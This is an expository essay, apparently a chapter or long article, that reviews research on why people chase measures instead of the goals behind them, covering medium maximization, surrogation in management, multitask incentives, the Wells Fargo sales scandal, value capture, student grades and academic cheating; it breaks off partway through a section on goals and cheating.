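People may favor a measure over the goal behind it because they are rewarded for it, because they mistake it for the goal, or because they have come to care about the measure itself. Researchers can study these reasons more directly in workers and consumers than in students, because they can hand out points or bonuses and then change what those are worth, which a school can hardly do with exam marks.

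### Working for points

*Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu and colleagues, 2003) studies the effect of a medium, a token such as points or money that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. In one experiment, students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the shorter task, as one would expect, since vanilla is the more popular flavor and few people want an extra minute of work.

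A second group had the same choice, but their work earned points that they exchanged for the ice cream. Six minutes earned 60 points and seven minutes earned 100. Students could trade 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and took the pistachio. If the two groups had similar tastes, the points led roughly a quarter of the students to work longer for ice cream they would otherwise have turned down.

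Hsee and colleagues attribute this to an illusion of advantage, in which 100 points look better than 60 even to someone who prefers what the 60 points buy. They describe two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain outcome seem certain, as when a job pays a guaranteed 50 points that buy only a raffle ticket. It can also hide diminishing returns. Someone who earns ten points an hour seems to be making steady progress, even if the first 50 points buy a bicycle and the next 50 only add a bell.

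Some students may have assumed the pistachio was better ice cream because it required more points. That could have swayed those with no strong preference, but it is a less likely explanation for students who knew they preferred vanilla. Either way, they exchanged their points for ice cream, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have worked for points they couldn't exchange for anything. They seem to have chosen a poor way to get what they wanted.

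Money can mislead people in a similar way. Spiller and Ariely (2020) note that people respond to the face value of prices and wages even when the real value stays the same. A worker may be pleased with a 5% raise in a year when prices also rise 5%.

Hsee later ran experiments in which earning more was pointless. According to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*, he reasoned that if people still earned too much with no reason to earn more, the overearning had to be real. Participants listened to music at a computer and could interrupt it with a harsh noise to earn chocolates. They then had some time to eat the chocolates and had to leave the rest behind.

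HuffPost reports that people who earned chocolates at a high rate ended up with 10.74 on average, though they had predicted they would eat only 3.75 and actually ate 4.26. People who earned at a low rate ended up with fewer than they had predicted they would eat. Both groups put up with the noise for about the same length of time, so they seem to have worked for as long as felt reasonable, regardless of how much they had earned.

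This comes closer to wanting a score for its own sake, because the extra chocolates were no use to anyone. But in another version of the experiment, some participants got a message after 12 chocolates saying they had reached the limit. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that they listened to less noise and rated themselves happier than participants without a limit. People who valued a bigger pile of chocolates for its own sake should have found the limit annoying. Hsee and his colleagues call the behavior mindless accumulation, which sounds more like a habit than a desire. Outside the laboratory, it usually makes sense to keep earning while the pay is good, and people may not stop to ask whether it still does.

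### When managers mistake the measure for the strategy

The accounting scholar Yuji Ijiri called figures that people use to convey the state of something else "surrogates". Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) built on his work in *Lost in Translation*, where they coined the term "surrogation" for treating such a figure as if it were the thing it represents.

Suppose a hotel manager has to improve customer satisfaction, and head office sends her a survey score every month. At first she treats the score as a rough guide. A year later she reports a rise from 7.8 to 8.1 as an improvement in satisfaction, although the hotel's only change was to send the survey mainly to regular guests. She believes her report because she has stopped noticing the difference between the score and satisfaction itself.

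Choi and colleagues explain surrogation through attribute substitution, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's idea that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without realizing it. This happens when what they need to judge is hard to observe, a substitute comes easily to mind, and they don't consciously reject the substitute. The manager can't see how satisfied thousands of guests are, but she can see the score on her screen.

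In two experiments, people in the role of managers were more likely to surrogate when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategy than when it depended on several. This may be because measures sometimes conflict, which reminds people that none of them is the strategy itself. If complaints and the survey score rise in the same month, the hotel manager has to ask which better reflects how guests feel.

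In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found that people surrogated less when they had selected the strategy themselves. Taking part in deliberations without making the choice did not seem to help. Someone who has picked "guests should want to come back" over two other strategies presumably has a clearer idea of what it means apart from any score, and may also feel more committed to it.

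Later studies support parts of this account. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, had 80 people make decisions for an imaginary company. Those who were paid for performance surrogated more than those on fixed pay. Whether the company's culture stressed control or flexibility made no difference. However, participants could earn up to $9 depending on their condition and decisions, so some of those who favored the paid measure may have understood that it wasn't the strategy and just wanted the money.

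Money can't be the whole explanation, because Paul Black and colleagues reported in 2021 that managers can surrogate, or treat a measure as if it were the strategy it stands for, merely because they see the measure, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (2024), suggests why. People's brains responded to measures somewhat as they do to concrete words, and to strategies somewhat as they do to abstract ones. Greater brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation. This fits the idea that people fall back on the measure unless they make an effort to think about the strategy, but it could also be that careful people respond more slowly and make fewer mistakes.

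Pay may lead to surrogation indirectly. In experiments by Jeremiah Bentley, paying people on a single measure led them to distort their decisions in its favor, and they then came to believe that the measure had more influence on the real outcome. Bentley thinks they were reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. A salesman who pushes expensive warranties to meet his target, for example, may persuade himself that customers need them. When people could explain their decisions in writing, they distorted them less and surrogated less. This effect was larger among people who cared a lot about being consistent, as Bentley's explanation predicts.

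Surrogation is sometimes deliberate and sometimes harmless. Jeff Reinking and colleagues studied 27 managers and concluded that senior executives deliberately design dashboards so that the managers below them will treat the measures as the strategy. A warehouse supervisor who thinks only about shipping orders on time may serve customers well, as long as someone above her watches for broken goods.

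A manager who surrogates, meaning she treats a measure as if it were the goal, has made a factual mistake, and her values may not have changed. The hotel manager still wants satisfied guests. If a colleague showed her that the survey had missed everyone who left angry, she should care less about its score of 8.1.

### How pay moves effort without changing values

Economists can explain much of this behavior without assuming that anyone is confused. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. Effort is a burden to her, and time she spends on one task is unavailable for the others. If her employer pays more for one task, she gives up more money by working on the others.

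Suppose Rosa, a mechanic, divides an eight-hour day between careful repairs and looking after customers. She likes both but gets tired of each, so the first hour of either is worth $40 to her, and each further hour is worth $4 less than the one before. The garage introduces a bonus for customer ratings, which comes to $16 for every hour she spends with customers.

| Hour of the same work | Repairs | Customers, no bonus | Customers, with bonus |
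|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $40 | $40 | $56 |
| 2nd | $36 | $36 | $52 |
| 3rd | $32 | $32 | $48 |
| 4th | $28 | $28 | $44 |
| 5th | $24 | $24 | $40 |
| 6th | $20 | $20 | $36 |
| 7th | $16 | $16 | $32 |
| 8th | $12 | $12 | $28 |

Rosa fills her day with the eight hours that are worth most to her. Without the bonus, she spends four hours on repairs and four with customers. With the bonus, she spends two hours on repairs and six with customers, because her sixth hour with customers is now worth $36, while her third hour of repairs is worth $32. If the bonus were $32 an hour, she would do no repairs, since even her eighth hour with customers would be worth $44.

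The repairs column is the same throughout. Rosa enjoys fixing brakes as much as she did before, and she knows that a good rating doesn't mean the brakes are safe. If the garage drops the bonus, she goes back to four hours of each. While the bonus is in place, the owner sees ratings go up and may conclude that it is a success.

The model helps explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when good, objective measures of output are available and workers respond strongly to incentives. Rosa does a reasonable amount of both jobs without a bonus because she likes the work. A strong incentive for the part her employer can measure may do more harm by worsening her repairs than good by making customers happier.

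Hospitals seem to have behaved much like Rosa. Capkun, Cianciaruso and Sinha (2025), in *Mandatory Patient Surveys and Hospital Resource Allocation*, studied what happened when regulators required American hospitals to survey patients about their experience, first in a Maryland pilot in 2003 and then nationwide in 2007. Mortality rose at the affected hospitals relative to comparable ones. The affected hospitals also shifted spending from clinical to non-clinical items, as the multitask model predicts if patients can judge food and noise more easily than treatment.

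Mortality rose before the hospitals' ratings became public, so Capkun and colleagues attribute the increase to measurement rather than disclosure. However, administrators may already have been preparing for the ratings to be published. The comparison also assumes that mortality would have followed the same course in both groups of hospitals without the surveys. Even if the surveys caused the increase, the study can't show whether administrators had come to think of patient ratings as good care or were moving money to where it would be noticed.

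Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) similarly cautions that rewarding employees mainly for high ratings may discourage them from spending time on technical work that customers can't judge, as in auto repair, healthcare and education. Rewarding good ratings does much less harm in a coffee shop or salon, where friendliness, speed and atmosphere make up most of what customers pay for.

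### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The best-known business example of surrogation is the American bank Wells Fargo. Its strategy was to build long-term relationships with customers, and it measured its success by cross-selling, the number of products each customer had. The bank pressed branch staff to reach a target of eight products per household. In September 2016, regulators fined it $185 million after employees opened accounts without customers' permission. The bank had fired about 5,300 people over such practices, and a later review found up to 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts.

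Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, one of the researchers who coined the term surrogation, argued in 2019 that management had let the cross-selling figure replace the strategy. The case shows score-seeking on a large scale, because opening a credit card without a customer's knowledge raises the number of products without improving the customer's relationship with the bank.

It shows much less about motives. An employee who opens an account in a customer's name and hides it knows that she isn't building a relationship, so she can't have confused the measure with the goal. Wanting a bonus and fearing for her job are enough to explain what she did. Surrogation is more plausible among executives, who saw the totals and seldom met the customers. They might sincerely have read a rising number as evidence of loyalty. But the figure also impressed investors, so executives who owned shares had a financial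 reason not to examine it closely.

### When a number takes over a person's values

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a deeper change called value capture. Someone whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. *Value Capture* tells of a relative of Nguyen's who went on a long European vacation with two friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps, and they canceled dinners when their Fitbits showed they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the opera.

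John and Shelley may have known that a step count is a crude guide to health, and that health isn't the only thing that makes a vacation good, yet still arranged their days around their step counts. Nguyen's other examples include likes on Twitter, citation rates and grade point averages.

Nguyen thinks clear metrics have an advantage over vaguer values, both in private reasoning and in public justification. At the end of a day, it is easier to say whether you walked 10,000 steps than whether you were a good friend. Numbers are also easier to defend to other people. Someone who knows a pupil can learn a lot from a teacher's description of how she has begun to argue with the books she reads, but an admissions officer with 4,000 applications can't do much with it. A B+ means roughly the same to everyone and can go into an average. Nguyen draws here on the historian Theodore Porter, who argued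 that institutions strip information of its context so that people elsewhere can use it.

Games also give people simple numerical goals, and Nguyen, who has often defended games, doesn't object to that. A person playing a board game might spend two hours trying hard to collect more wooden sheep than her sister. She wants the sheep for the sake of an absorbing contest, and she stops caring about them when the game ends. If the evening was dull, she can pick a different game next time. In *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores are so enjoyable in games but so draining in working life. A citation count has no end point, so an academic who adopts it as her goal may never step back and ask whether chasing it has made her work any better. Unlike the board game player, she also depends on her score for her job.

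The people who designed an institution's metric also had their own purposes. In a talk abstract published by Ohio State University, Nguyen argues that value capture makes people outsource the ongoing process of deciding exactly what they value, often to measures that suit bureaucratic management. He says they buy their values "off the rack" when they should tailor them in light of their own experience.

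Even if much of this is right, an off-the-rack value may sometimes be useful. A man recovering from a heart attack may do better with a daily step goal than with a subtle idea of health, because he can't reinterpret the goal to suit himself. Standard measures can also protect people from favoritism. Nguyen doesn't want to abolish them, and argues for keeping a variety of values, some suited to large institutions and others to a person or a small group. The argument's bigger weakness is its evidence. Nguyen's relative saw what John and Shelley did but not why they did it, and they may have been bored by opera.

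Law schools are a better-documented case, which Nguyen relies on. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years interviewing people at American law schools about the rankings published by *U.S. News & World Report*. Before the rankings, schools could pursue quite different missions, such as producing legal scholarship or training lawyers for the local community. The rankings placed every school on a single list, using a formula that gave weight to factors such as students' entrance test scores and little credit for a distinctive mission.

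Espeland and Sauder found that schools responded to the formula by moving scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high test scores, and that some gave their own graduates temporary jobs, which raised the schools' employment figures. Many of the administrators responsible thought the rankings were a poor measure of a law school, but they knew they could lose applicants, donations and even their jobs if their school fell in rank, so the multitask model explains most of their behavior.

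Nguyen is more interested in the applicants. A ranking lets someone choosing a law school assume that she wants to go to the best one that will take her, when she would otherwise have to think about what she wants from a legal education. She may never ask what the school is best at. This would be value capture if the rank replaced her own judgment. But many law firms also prefer graduates of highly ranked schools, so an applicant who cares only about getting a good job could choose the same way.

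### What people do after the rewards end

The simplest way to tell whether people's values have changed or they are just responding to pay is to stop paying them and see whether they keep chasing the measure. Rosa should go back to her repairs within a day, while someone who wants the number for itself should keep pursuing it, even if it leaves them somewhat worse off.

Someone who has mistaken the number for the goal should also carry on, so a second step is necessary: show her where they come apart. These are the clearest predictions for each case:

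| Why the person chases the measure | After the pay stops | After she also learns that the measure misses the goal |
|---|---|---|
| It pays | She stops | No further change |
| She mistakes it for the goal | She continues | She stops |
| She values it for itself | She continues | She continues |

Removing a reward is an imperfect test of whether people have become attached to the measure. They may carry on out of habit, because they expect the bonus to come back, or because a good number still impresses their colleagues. Rewards can also reduce interest in an activity (the undermining effect), so a worker may drop the task when the pay stops even if she has become somewhat attached to the score. A researcher would have to let some time pass, keep the results private and make the goal as easy to pursue as the measure.

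Choi and colleagues' 2012 research was a partial test of this kind. People who had surrogated kept favoring the measure after the incentive was gone, and even when the incentives had changed so that favoring it cost them money. The multitask model can't explain this, since Rosa would have switched as soon as the incentives changed. It also can't easily explain why selecting a strategy reduces surrogation, because selecting one doesn't change what the measure pays. The finding about paying on several measures is less useful here, because Rosa would also divide her time more evenly if she got a bonus for sound brakes as well as for good ratings.

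Those results are good evidence that pay can change how people think about a measure, at least for the length of an experiment. The change looks more like a mistaken belief than a new value, since the participants had no history with the measure and little reason to grow fond of it. The brain-imaging results also suggest that people can overcome surrogation with effort.

Wells Fargo unintentionally ran a rough version of the same test outside the laboratory. The bank abolished product sales goals for branch staff on October 1, 2016, and reported that customers opened 44% fewer checking accounts that month than a year earlier. If employees had come to value sales for their own sake, they should have kept selling. But the scandal that had broken only weeks before could also explain the drop, because it must have driven away many customers and gave any employee still keen to open accounts good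 reason to be careful.

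## Whether students want grades for themselves or for what grades bring

Schools can't easily change what grades are worth, so researchers studying why students pursue them have mostly had to look for situations where a result matters unusually much or not at all.

The two main hypotheses, that students want grades as a means or as an end, make these predictions:

| Situation | If grades are a means | If grades are an end |
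|---|---|---|
| The final exam could lift a B to an A | Extra effort | Extra effort |
| Nobody will ever see the grade | No effort just to raise it | As much effort as for a visible grade |
| The test has no consequences | Little effort unless someone pays for it | Full effort, so payment changes little |

The hypotheses make the same prediction about the final exam but different predictions about the other two situations. Even in those two, hard work is difficult to interpret, because a student who enjoys the subject may work hard whatever she thinks of grades. A lack of effort is more informative. The imaginary choice between two courses with hidden grades belongs in the middle row, and its closest equivalent in real universities is pass/fail grading.

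### Grades as currency

The sociologists Howard Becker, Blanche Geer and Everett Hughes gave the classic account of grades as a means to other ends in *Making the Grade* (1968), a study of undergraduates at the University of Kansas. They described grades as the currency of the campus. Students needed a good enough average to stay enrolled and for much of what they cared about outside class, such as joining a fraternity or holding office in a student organization.

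*What Are Grades Made Of* treats grades as part of an economy inside the university that helps determine how many students each department gets. A department short of students can attract them by grading generously, and may lose them if it has to stop. According to Conversable Economist's *Grade Inflation Evidence from Two Policies* (2014), this happened after Wellesley College capped average grades at 3.3, about a B+. Students became less likely to take courses or major in the departments that had graded most generously, and economics gained students at the expense of other social sciences. Some students may have left because a lower grade made them think they were bad at the subject.

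Grades can be valuable outside the university even if the course taught nothing useful. The economist Michael Spence showed how in 1973. Suppose an employer pays more to graduates with an A in logic, although the job involves no logic. A quick learner can earn the A with 40 hours of study, while a slow learner needs 120. If the better pay is worth 80 hours of study to each of them, only the quick learner will study for the A. The employer can then rely on the A as a sign of ability, even if the graduate has since forgotten the logic.

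In the model of teaching in *Optimal Grading* (Zubrickas, 2014), teachers care about what students learn, and students care about showing employers how able they are. The model assumes, but doesn't test, that students don't want an A for itself.

A policy at Cornell University provides some evidence about real students. *Grade Information and Grade Inflation* (Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman, 2009) reports that the Faculty Senate voted in April 1996 to publish each course's median grade online and print it on transcripts. The medians went online first and still weren't on transcripts when the researchers did their analysis. Students could therefore look up which courses had high medians, but employers couldn't see this on a transcript.

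Once students had this information, they moved toward courses with higher medians. In an earlier paper on the same policy, *Quest for Knowledge and Pursuit of Grades*, Bar and Zussman (2005) predicted that the most talented students would be less drawn to lenient courses. Their data supported the prediction, presumably because the best students could expect an A almost anywhere.

This is good evidence that grades influence which courses students take, but both hypotheses predict it. Printing the medians on transcripts would have been a better test. An A looks less impressive next to a median of A, so a student who wants to impress employers would have less reason to take the easy course, while a student who wants the A for itself would still take it. The results might still be hard to interpret, because Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2012) showed with a simple model in *Putting Grades in Context*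 that publishing grade distributions can change enrollment in complicated ways and make some transcripts less informative.

### When self-worth depends on grades

Some students seem to want an A because of how it would make them feel. Brad Bushman, Scott Moeller and Jennifer Crocker (2011) tried to measure the strength of this desire by asking students to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they liked and how much they wanted various pleasures. Live Science's *College Students Value Self-Esteem Over Sex* reports that 130 students rated their favorite food, their favorite sexual activity and experiences that boosted their self-esteem. Another 152 also rated getting paid, seeing a best friend and drinking alcohol.

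Students rated boosts to self-esteem highest overall, although women rated them about the same as money and friends. But a good grade was only one example of a boost. Ohio State University's *Young People Say Sex, Paychecks Come In Second To Self-Esteem* (2011) mentions compliments as another, so we can't tell from the ratings how much students wanted grades in particular.

The ranking also changed in a wider group. Bushman, Moeller and colleagues (2012) surveyed 867 American adults in *Investigating the Link Between Liking Versus Wanting Self-Esteem and Depression*. The respondents valued self-esteem boosts more than sex or alcohol, but no more than food, money or friends. They liked self-esteem boosts more than they wanted them, but wanted their paycheck more than they liked receiving it, which makes sense for something people value mainly for what it buys.

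The 2011 research tested behavior as well as collecting ratings. Students took what they believed was an intelligence test. The researchers then told them that if they waited ten more minutes, they could have it rescored by a method that usually gave higher results. Students were more likely to wait if their desire for self-esteem boosts was strong compared with how much they enjoyed them.

The students who stayed gave up ten minutes to get a higher score for the same answers, though no job or university place depended on it. This is about as close as any of these studies comes to showing that people want a score for itself. But the students thought the test measured their intelligence, and they could tell themselves that the new method was more accurate, so they may just have wanted to feel clever, like the people in Dommer's experiments.

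Crocker has also studied people whose self-esteem depends on success in a particular area. Crocker and Park (2011) call this dependence a contingency of self-worth. Students whose self-esteem depends strongly on academic success agree with statements such as "I feel better about myself when I know I'm doing well academically." For them, a bad mark in organic chemistry also lowers their self-esteem.

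*When grades determine self-worth* (2003) studied 122 engineering and psychology students. Their self-esteem rose on days when they got good grades and fell on days when they got poor ones. The drop was largest among students who based their self-worth on academic success, and women in engineering were especially vulnerable to it.

Crocker and two colleagues also followed college seniors who were waiting to hear from graduate schools. The students rated their self-esteem and mood twice a week for two months, and also whenever a school replied. Students whose self-esteem depended heavily on academic success thought better of themselves after an acceptance and worse after a rejection, and in the most extreme cases the falls were much larger than the rises. Students whose self-esteem depended less on academic success were also happy to get in, but it didn't change their opinion of themselves.

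The seniors had also written about what getting in would mean. One whose self-worth depended heavily on academic performance wrote that it would show she was "one of the best students of an even more select group." Another, whose self-worth depended less on it, described "an opportunity to gain the knowledge and skills I need" for research.

The first student doesn't mention a career, but she still seems to want admission as proof that she is good, rather than for its own sake. If she learned that the university had confused her with another applicant, most of her pride would probably vanish, because the letter would prove nothing about her. Pride in a grade can work the same way. The grade is then a means to self-esteem, and unlike a grade that gets someone a job, it can serve its purpose without anyone else seeing it.

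Some students even accept a lower score to protect their self-esteem. Crocker and Park describe experiments in which students whose self-worth depended heavily on academic performance skipped practice before a difficult task, or chose to do it while listening to music that would make them do worse. They did neither when the task was easy. If they failed, they could blame the music or the lack of practice, whereas someone who wanted the score for itself would have practiced. Among these students, only those who believed that effort can improve intelligence handicapped themselves this way.

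Self-esteem can still be a powerful reason to work. Crocker (2002), in *The Costs of Seeking Self-Esteem*, followed 642 students through their first year of college. Those who had based their self-worth on academics before they arrived spent more time studying in the second semester, even after she adjusted for their study time in the first. The extra hours don't seem to have earned them better grades. Crocker and Park report no correlation between basing self-worth on academics and grade average, after adjusting for personality and other sources of self-worth. They suspect that these students focused on proving their intelligence instead of developing it.

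### Effort near a grade cutoff

Researchers can use letter grades to test how much students care about reaching the next grade. Suppose a course gives a B for an average of 80, and the final exam counts for a quarter of the total. Before the exam, Maya has an average of 78, so she needs 86 on it to get a B. Noah has 75 and needs 95. Omar has 84, so a 68 would keep his B, and even a perfect score wouldn't get him an A. Maya has the most to gain from another evening of study.

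Grant and Green (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Thresholds*, worked out what students should do if they care about the letter grade and can't predict their exam score exactly. As averages increase, effort should rise steeply, peak somewhat below a cutoff, and then fall more gradually. The students who work hardest should have at least an even chance of getting over the cutoff. A student right at the cutoff should do some extra work in case she has bad luck. Despite these differences in effort, stronger students should finish with higher averages than weaker ones.

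They tested these predictions on the records of five instructors at two Texas universities. Four of the instructors, who taught 3,434 of the students, made the final exam compulsory. Students knew the formula for their grade and could work out what they needed.

All five predictions failed. Students just below a cutoff did not score reliably higher on the final than their earlier marks suggested, and the estimated differences rarely exceeded two points. Averages also did not bunch just above the cutoffs. If cutoffs made no difference, about 20% of averages would fall in the bottom two points of each ten-point grade range. After the final, the share was between 19% and 21% in every instructor's classes.

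The fifth instructor's students did respond to cutoffs when deciding whether to take the final. This instructor dropped each student's lowest test score, so students could skip the final without a penalty. They were more likely to take it the closer their average was to the next cutoff, and they were much keener to turn an F into a D than a B into an A. Among those who took the exam, being close to a cutoff made little or no difference to their scores.

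An earlier study, Oettinger's *The Effect Of Nonlinear Incentives On Performance* (2002), found that final averages clustered just above the grade cutoffs in an introductory economics course at the University of Texas at Austin, where the final exam counted for 40% of the grade. According to Grant and Green, being near a cutoff improved exam scores in that course by one point on average and three at most. They suggest that Oettinger's results differ from theirs because his students were stronger and his final exam counted for more.

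Grade cutoffs have surprisingly little effect on exam scores, given that students clearly know where the cutoffs are. Perhaps a few more hours of work at the end of a semester don't help much. Damon Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, offer a related explanation, which is that students may want a better grade but not know how to get it. In two field experiments with about 4,000 students, they asked some to set a goal for their result in a course and others to set a goal for how many online practice exams they would complete. The practice goals led students to complete more practice exams and probably improved their results a little. The goals for results had no reliable effect.

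If so, Grant and Green's results don't show that students care little about grades. They also can't show why students care, because Maya would have the same reason to study whether she wanted a B for its own sake or for a scholarship. Someone who only wanted the highest percentage she could get would ignore cutoffs.

Cutoffs could also matter to students who care mostly about rank. Grant and Green recount that Harvard introduced five broad grade groups in the 1880s partly to reduce "competition for marks." *Grading exams* analyzes a model in which such bands can have the opposite effect, with students who care mainly about rank often working harder for an A, B or C than for an exact score. One reason may be that a weaker student who could never match the best student's exact score might still earn the same letter.

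### Tests without consequences

In the experiments described so far, almost every score had some use, if only to boost self-esteem. A math test that counts for nothing comes closer to separating the hypotheses. In *Measuring Success in Education* (2019), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave such a test to students at two American high schools and four in Shanghai. Just before it began, they gave some of the Americans $25 in cash and told them they would lose a dollar for every question they didn't get right. Some students in Shanghai got a similar offer in Chinese currency. The students had no time to prepare, so the money could only affect their effort during the test.

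The American students did substantially better when money was at stake, so they had not been doing their best without it. If they had valued a high score for its own sake, they should already have been trying hard. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that years of testing make students care about every score they are given. But a student can be indifferent to her score on a researcher's math test and still care a great deal about her grades at school.

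The Shanghai students did equally well with and without the money. According to The Hechinger Report, both groups got almost twice as many questions right as the Americans who were paid. Gneezy (2018) attributed the contrast partly to "intrinsic motivation to perform well on the test," though wanting to do well on a test isn't intrinsic motivation in the usual sense. The Shanghai students may have enjoyed the problems, valued a high score or been used to taking every test seriously. Their scores also had less room to rise.

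We also can't necessarily infer much about grades from the Shanghai students' indifference to the money. Danila Medvedev and colleagues (2024) found that money had a bigger advantage over psychological incentives, such as competing with others, in the United States and Britain than in China, India, Mexico and South Africa. The payment may therefore have been a weaker incentive in Shanghai.

Steven Levitt and colleagues (2016) also offered pupils rewards for doing well on low-stakes tests. The Fordham Institute's *Better incentivizing student achievement* reports that $20 improved scores, and so did a $3 trophy with public recognition, though by less. A trophy has almost no cash value, so pupils will clearly work for a symbol of success, though the recognition that came with it could be reason enough to want it. The researchers found no sign that pupils tried less on later tests after the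 rewards stopped.

Rewards had no effect on pupils' scores when they had to wait a month to receive them. This counts against a simple version of the view that students want grades as a means to something else. If twenty dollars in four weeks won't make a pupil concentrate, a better job in eight years is unlikely to make her study tonight. Something more immediate probably does, such as her parents' reaction, her pride or the routine of doing homework after dinner. The comparison isn't exact, because a reward from a visiting researcher is easier to ignore than a future she has heard about since she was five.

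### When a means becomes a habit

None of these studies gives students a real grade that brings them nothing, so none cleanly separates the two hypotheses. Two findings count against the idea that most students want high scores for their own sake. American students tried harder on a test when they were paid, and some students whose self-worth depends on grades accepted lower scores to protect their pride. But the findings on delayed rewards suggest that students don't routinely calculate what each grade will be worth to them either.

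Perhaps many students first pursue grades as a means and then stop asking what the grades are for. Imagine that Priya learns at ten that good marks please her parents and will help her get into university. At 17 she checks her marks online every evening and rewrites a lab report for two extra points. She couldn't say what the two points would bring her, but she has never decided that they matter for their own sake either. She does what has worked for seven years. If the marks have also crowded out whatever she once liked about chemistry, her case is close to what Nguyen calls value capture.

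This would explain why delayed rewards fail to motivate pupils who still do their homework most nights. It also fits Grant and Green's main result, since a student who studies for every exam in her usual way won't do much more when she is two points short of a B.

Other results show that students do stop and think when they face an explicit decision. Students who could skip the final exam were more likely to take it when it could improve their grade, and Cornell students used published median grades to find leniently graded courses. Habit may explain routine evening study better than it explains these choices, where students can easily see what they stand to gain.

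Guilt and pride could also keep students working after they have lost sight of the purpose. Psychologists call this introjected motivation, in which people pressure themselves much as a parent or teacher once did. Liu, Scherfling and Corpus cite recent evidence that it increases substantially during college, as do motivation by outside rewards and a lack of any motivation. They suggest this is partly because students' self-worth depends on achievement. If Priya feels guilty whenever she misses two points she could have earned, she is working to avoid guilt as well as out of habit.

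To tell these motives apart, a researcher could wait until Priya has a university place that no later mark can affect, then tell her so. If she has been working from habit, she should ease off once she thinks about it. If she needs the marks to feel good about herself, she may carry on as long as she can see them. It starts to look as if she wants the marks for themselves only if she keeps rewriting lab reports for marks she will never see, while learning nothing from the work.

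American high school seniors who have college places are known for working less hard in the spring, which teachers call senioritis. This is only informal evidence, and grades still matter somewhat because colleges can withdraw an offer if a student's grades collapse. But if most seniors had come to want good grades for their own sake, getting into college shouldn't make much difference to how hard they work.

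## Performance-focused classrooms and cheating

A student who copies a classmate's answers in a chemistry exam gets a higher mark and learns no chemistry. Something must matter more to her than learning, at least that day. It could be the mark itself or what the mark brings, and we can't tell which from the cheating alone. Some cheating has little to do with high marks. Students often give time pressure and workload as reasons, and someone who copies a physics problem set at two in the morning may like physics but want to sleep.

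Cheating is more useful for testing whether classes that stress results make students readier to pursue a score when it teaches them nothing.

### Who cheats, and in which classes

Eric Anderman, Tripp Griesinger and Gwendolyn Westerfield found in a survey published in 1998 that middle school pupils who thought their class and school stressed performance were more likely to say they had cheated. However, cheating may itself change how a pupil sees the class. A boy who has copied his homework all term has a reason to call his teacher obsessed with marks, because that makes the copying look less like his fault.

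Anderman and Midgley (2004) followed pupils from middle school into high school. Those who moved from a less performance-focused math class to a more performance-focused one admitted to more cheating afterward. This is better evidence because it compares pupils with their earlier selves, so the increase can't merely reflect a difference between honest and dishonest children. But it could also be because high school math is harder and the grades matter more to colleges.

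Similarly, college students who admitted cheating were less interested in mastering the material, and more concerned with outside rewards, in the courses where they had cheated than in the courses where they hadn't. In the courses where they were honest, their motives resembled those of students who never cheated. So there may not be a fixed type of student who will do anything for a grade.

Researchers can also average the views of a whole class, which reduces the influence of any one student's excuses. Among 601 students in 31 language classes, cheating on exams and homework was less common in classes that saw their teacher as judging each student against their own earlier work. However, the students reported their own cheating, and teachers were not randomly assigned to classes.

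### How cheating comes to seem fair

*Academic Cheating, Achievement Orientations, and Culture Values* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential model by Tamera Murdock and Anderman, in which a student's decision to cheat depends on their answers to three questions: What is my purpose? Can I do this? What are the costs?

Suppose Daniel has a French test on Friday, and his teacher pins up the results in order of marks. He wants to finish near the top, and copying would help. He doubts he can get there honestly, because only a few students can. But he might be punished for copying, and he would feel guilty. If his teacher instead let everyone correct their mistakes and retake the test, copying would help him less, because he would miss the chance to find out what he had got wrong.

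How guilty a student feels about cheating depends partly on whom he blames. Murdock and colleagues asked undergraduates and graduate students to read about imaginary classes in which someone cheats. The descriptions varied in how well the teacher taught and whether the class stressed mastery or performance. When the class stressed performance, readers blamed the teacher more and the cheater less, and rated cheating as more acceptable and more likely. Their judgments of the class's fairness helped explain whom they blamed.

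Because the researchers wrote the descriptions, readers' views of their own teachers can't explain the difference. However, readers who had cheated judged the cases differently from those who hadn't. The bigger limitation is that it is much easier to excuse an imaginary student for cheating than to copy from a classmate.

Bad teaching had the same effects as a stress on performance, which poses a problem for the idea that competitive classes make students want good marks more. Readers who are told that a teacher explains nothing have no reason to think the student wants an A more, but they may think the student was denied a fair chance. A performance-focused class could likewise increase cheating by weakening students' objections to it, even if they want good marks no more than other students do. This explanation fits the earlier survey finding by Murdock and colleagues that students in classes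 that stressed evaluation tolerated cheating more, whatever their own goals.

Caroline Pulfrey and Fabrizio Butera give personal goals a larger role. They reported in 2013 that students who cared a lot about power and personal success were more likely to condone cheating, and that these students' wish to outdo others partly explained the link. This too is evidence about approval of cheating, which doesn't always match whether people cheat.

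### How well goals predict cheating

Zhao and colleagues pooled 80 studies from 27 countries, with 40,867 participants. Cheating had a correlation of −0.16 with what they call learning orientation (caring about mastery) and 0.09 with what they call performance orientation (caring about showing ability or winning approval).

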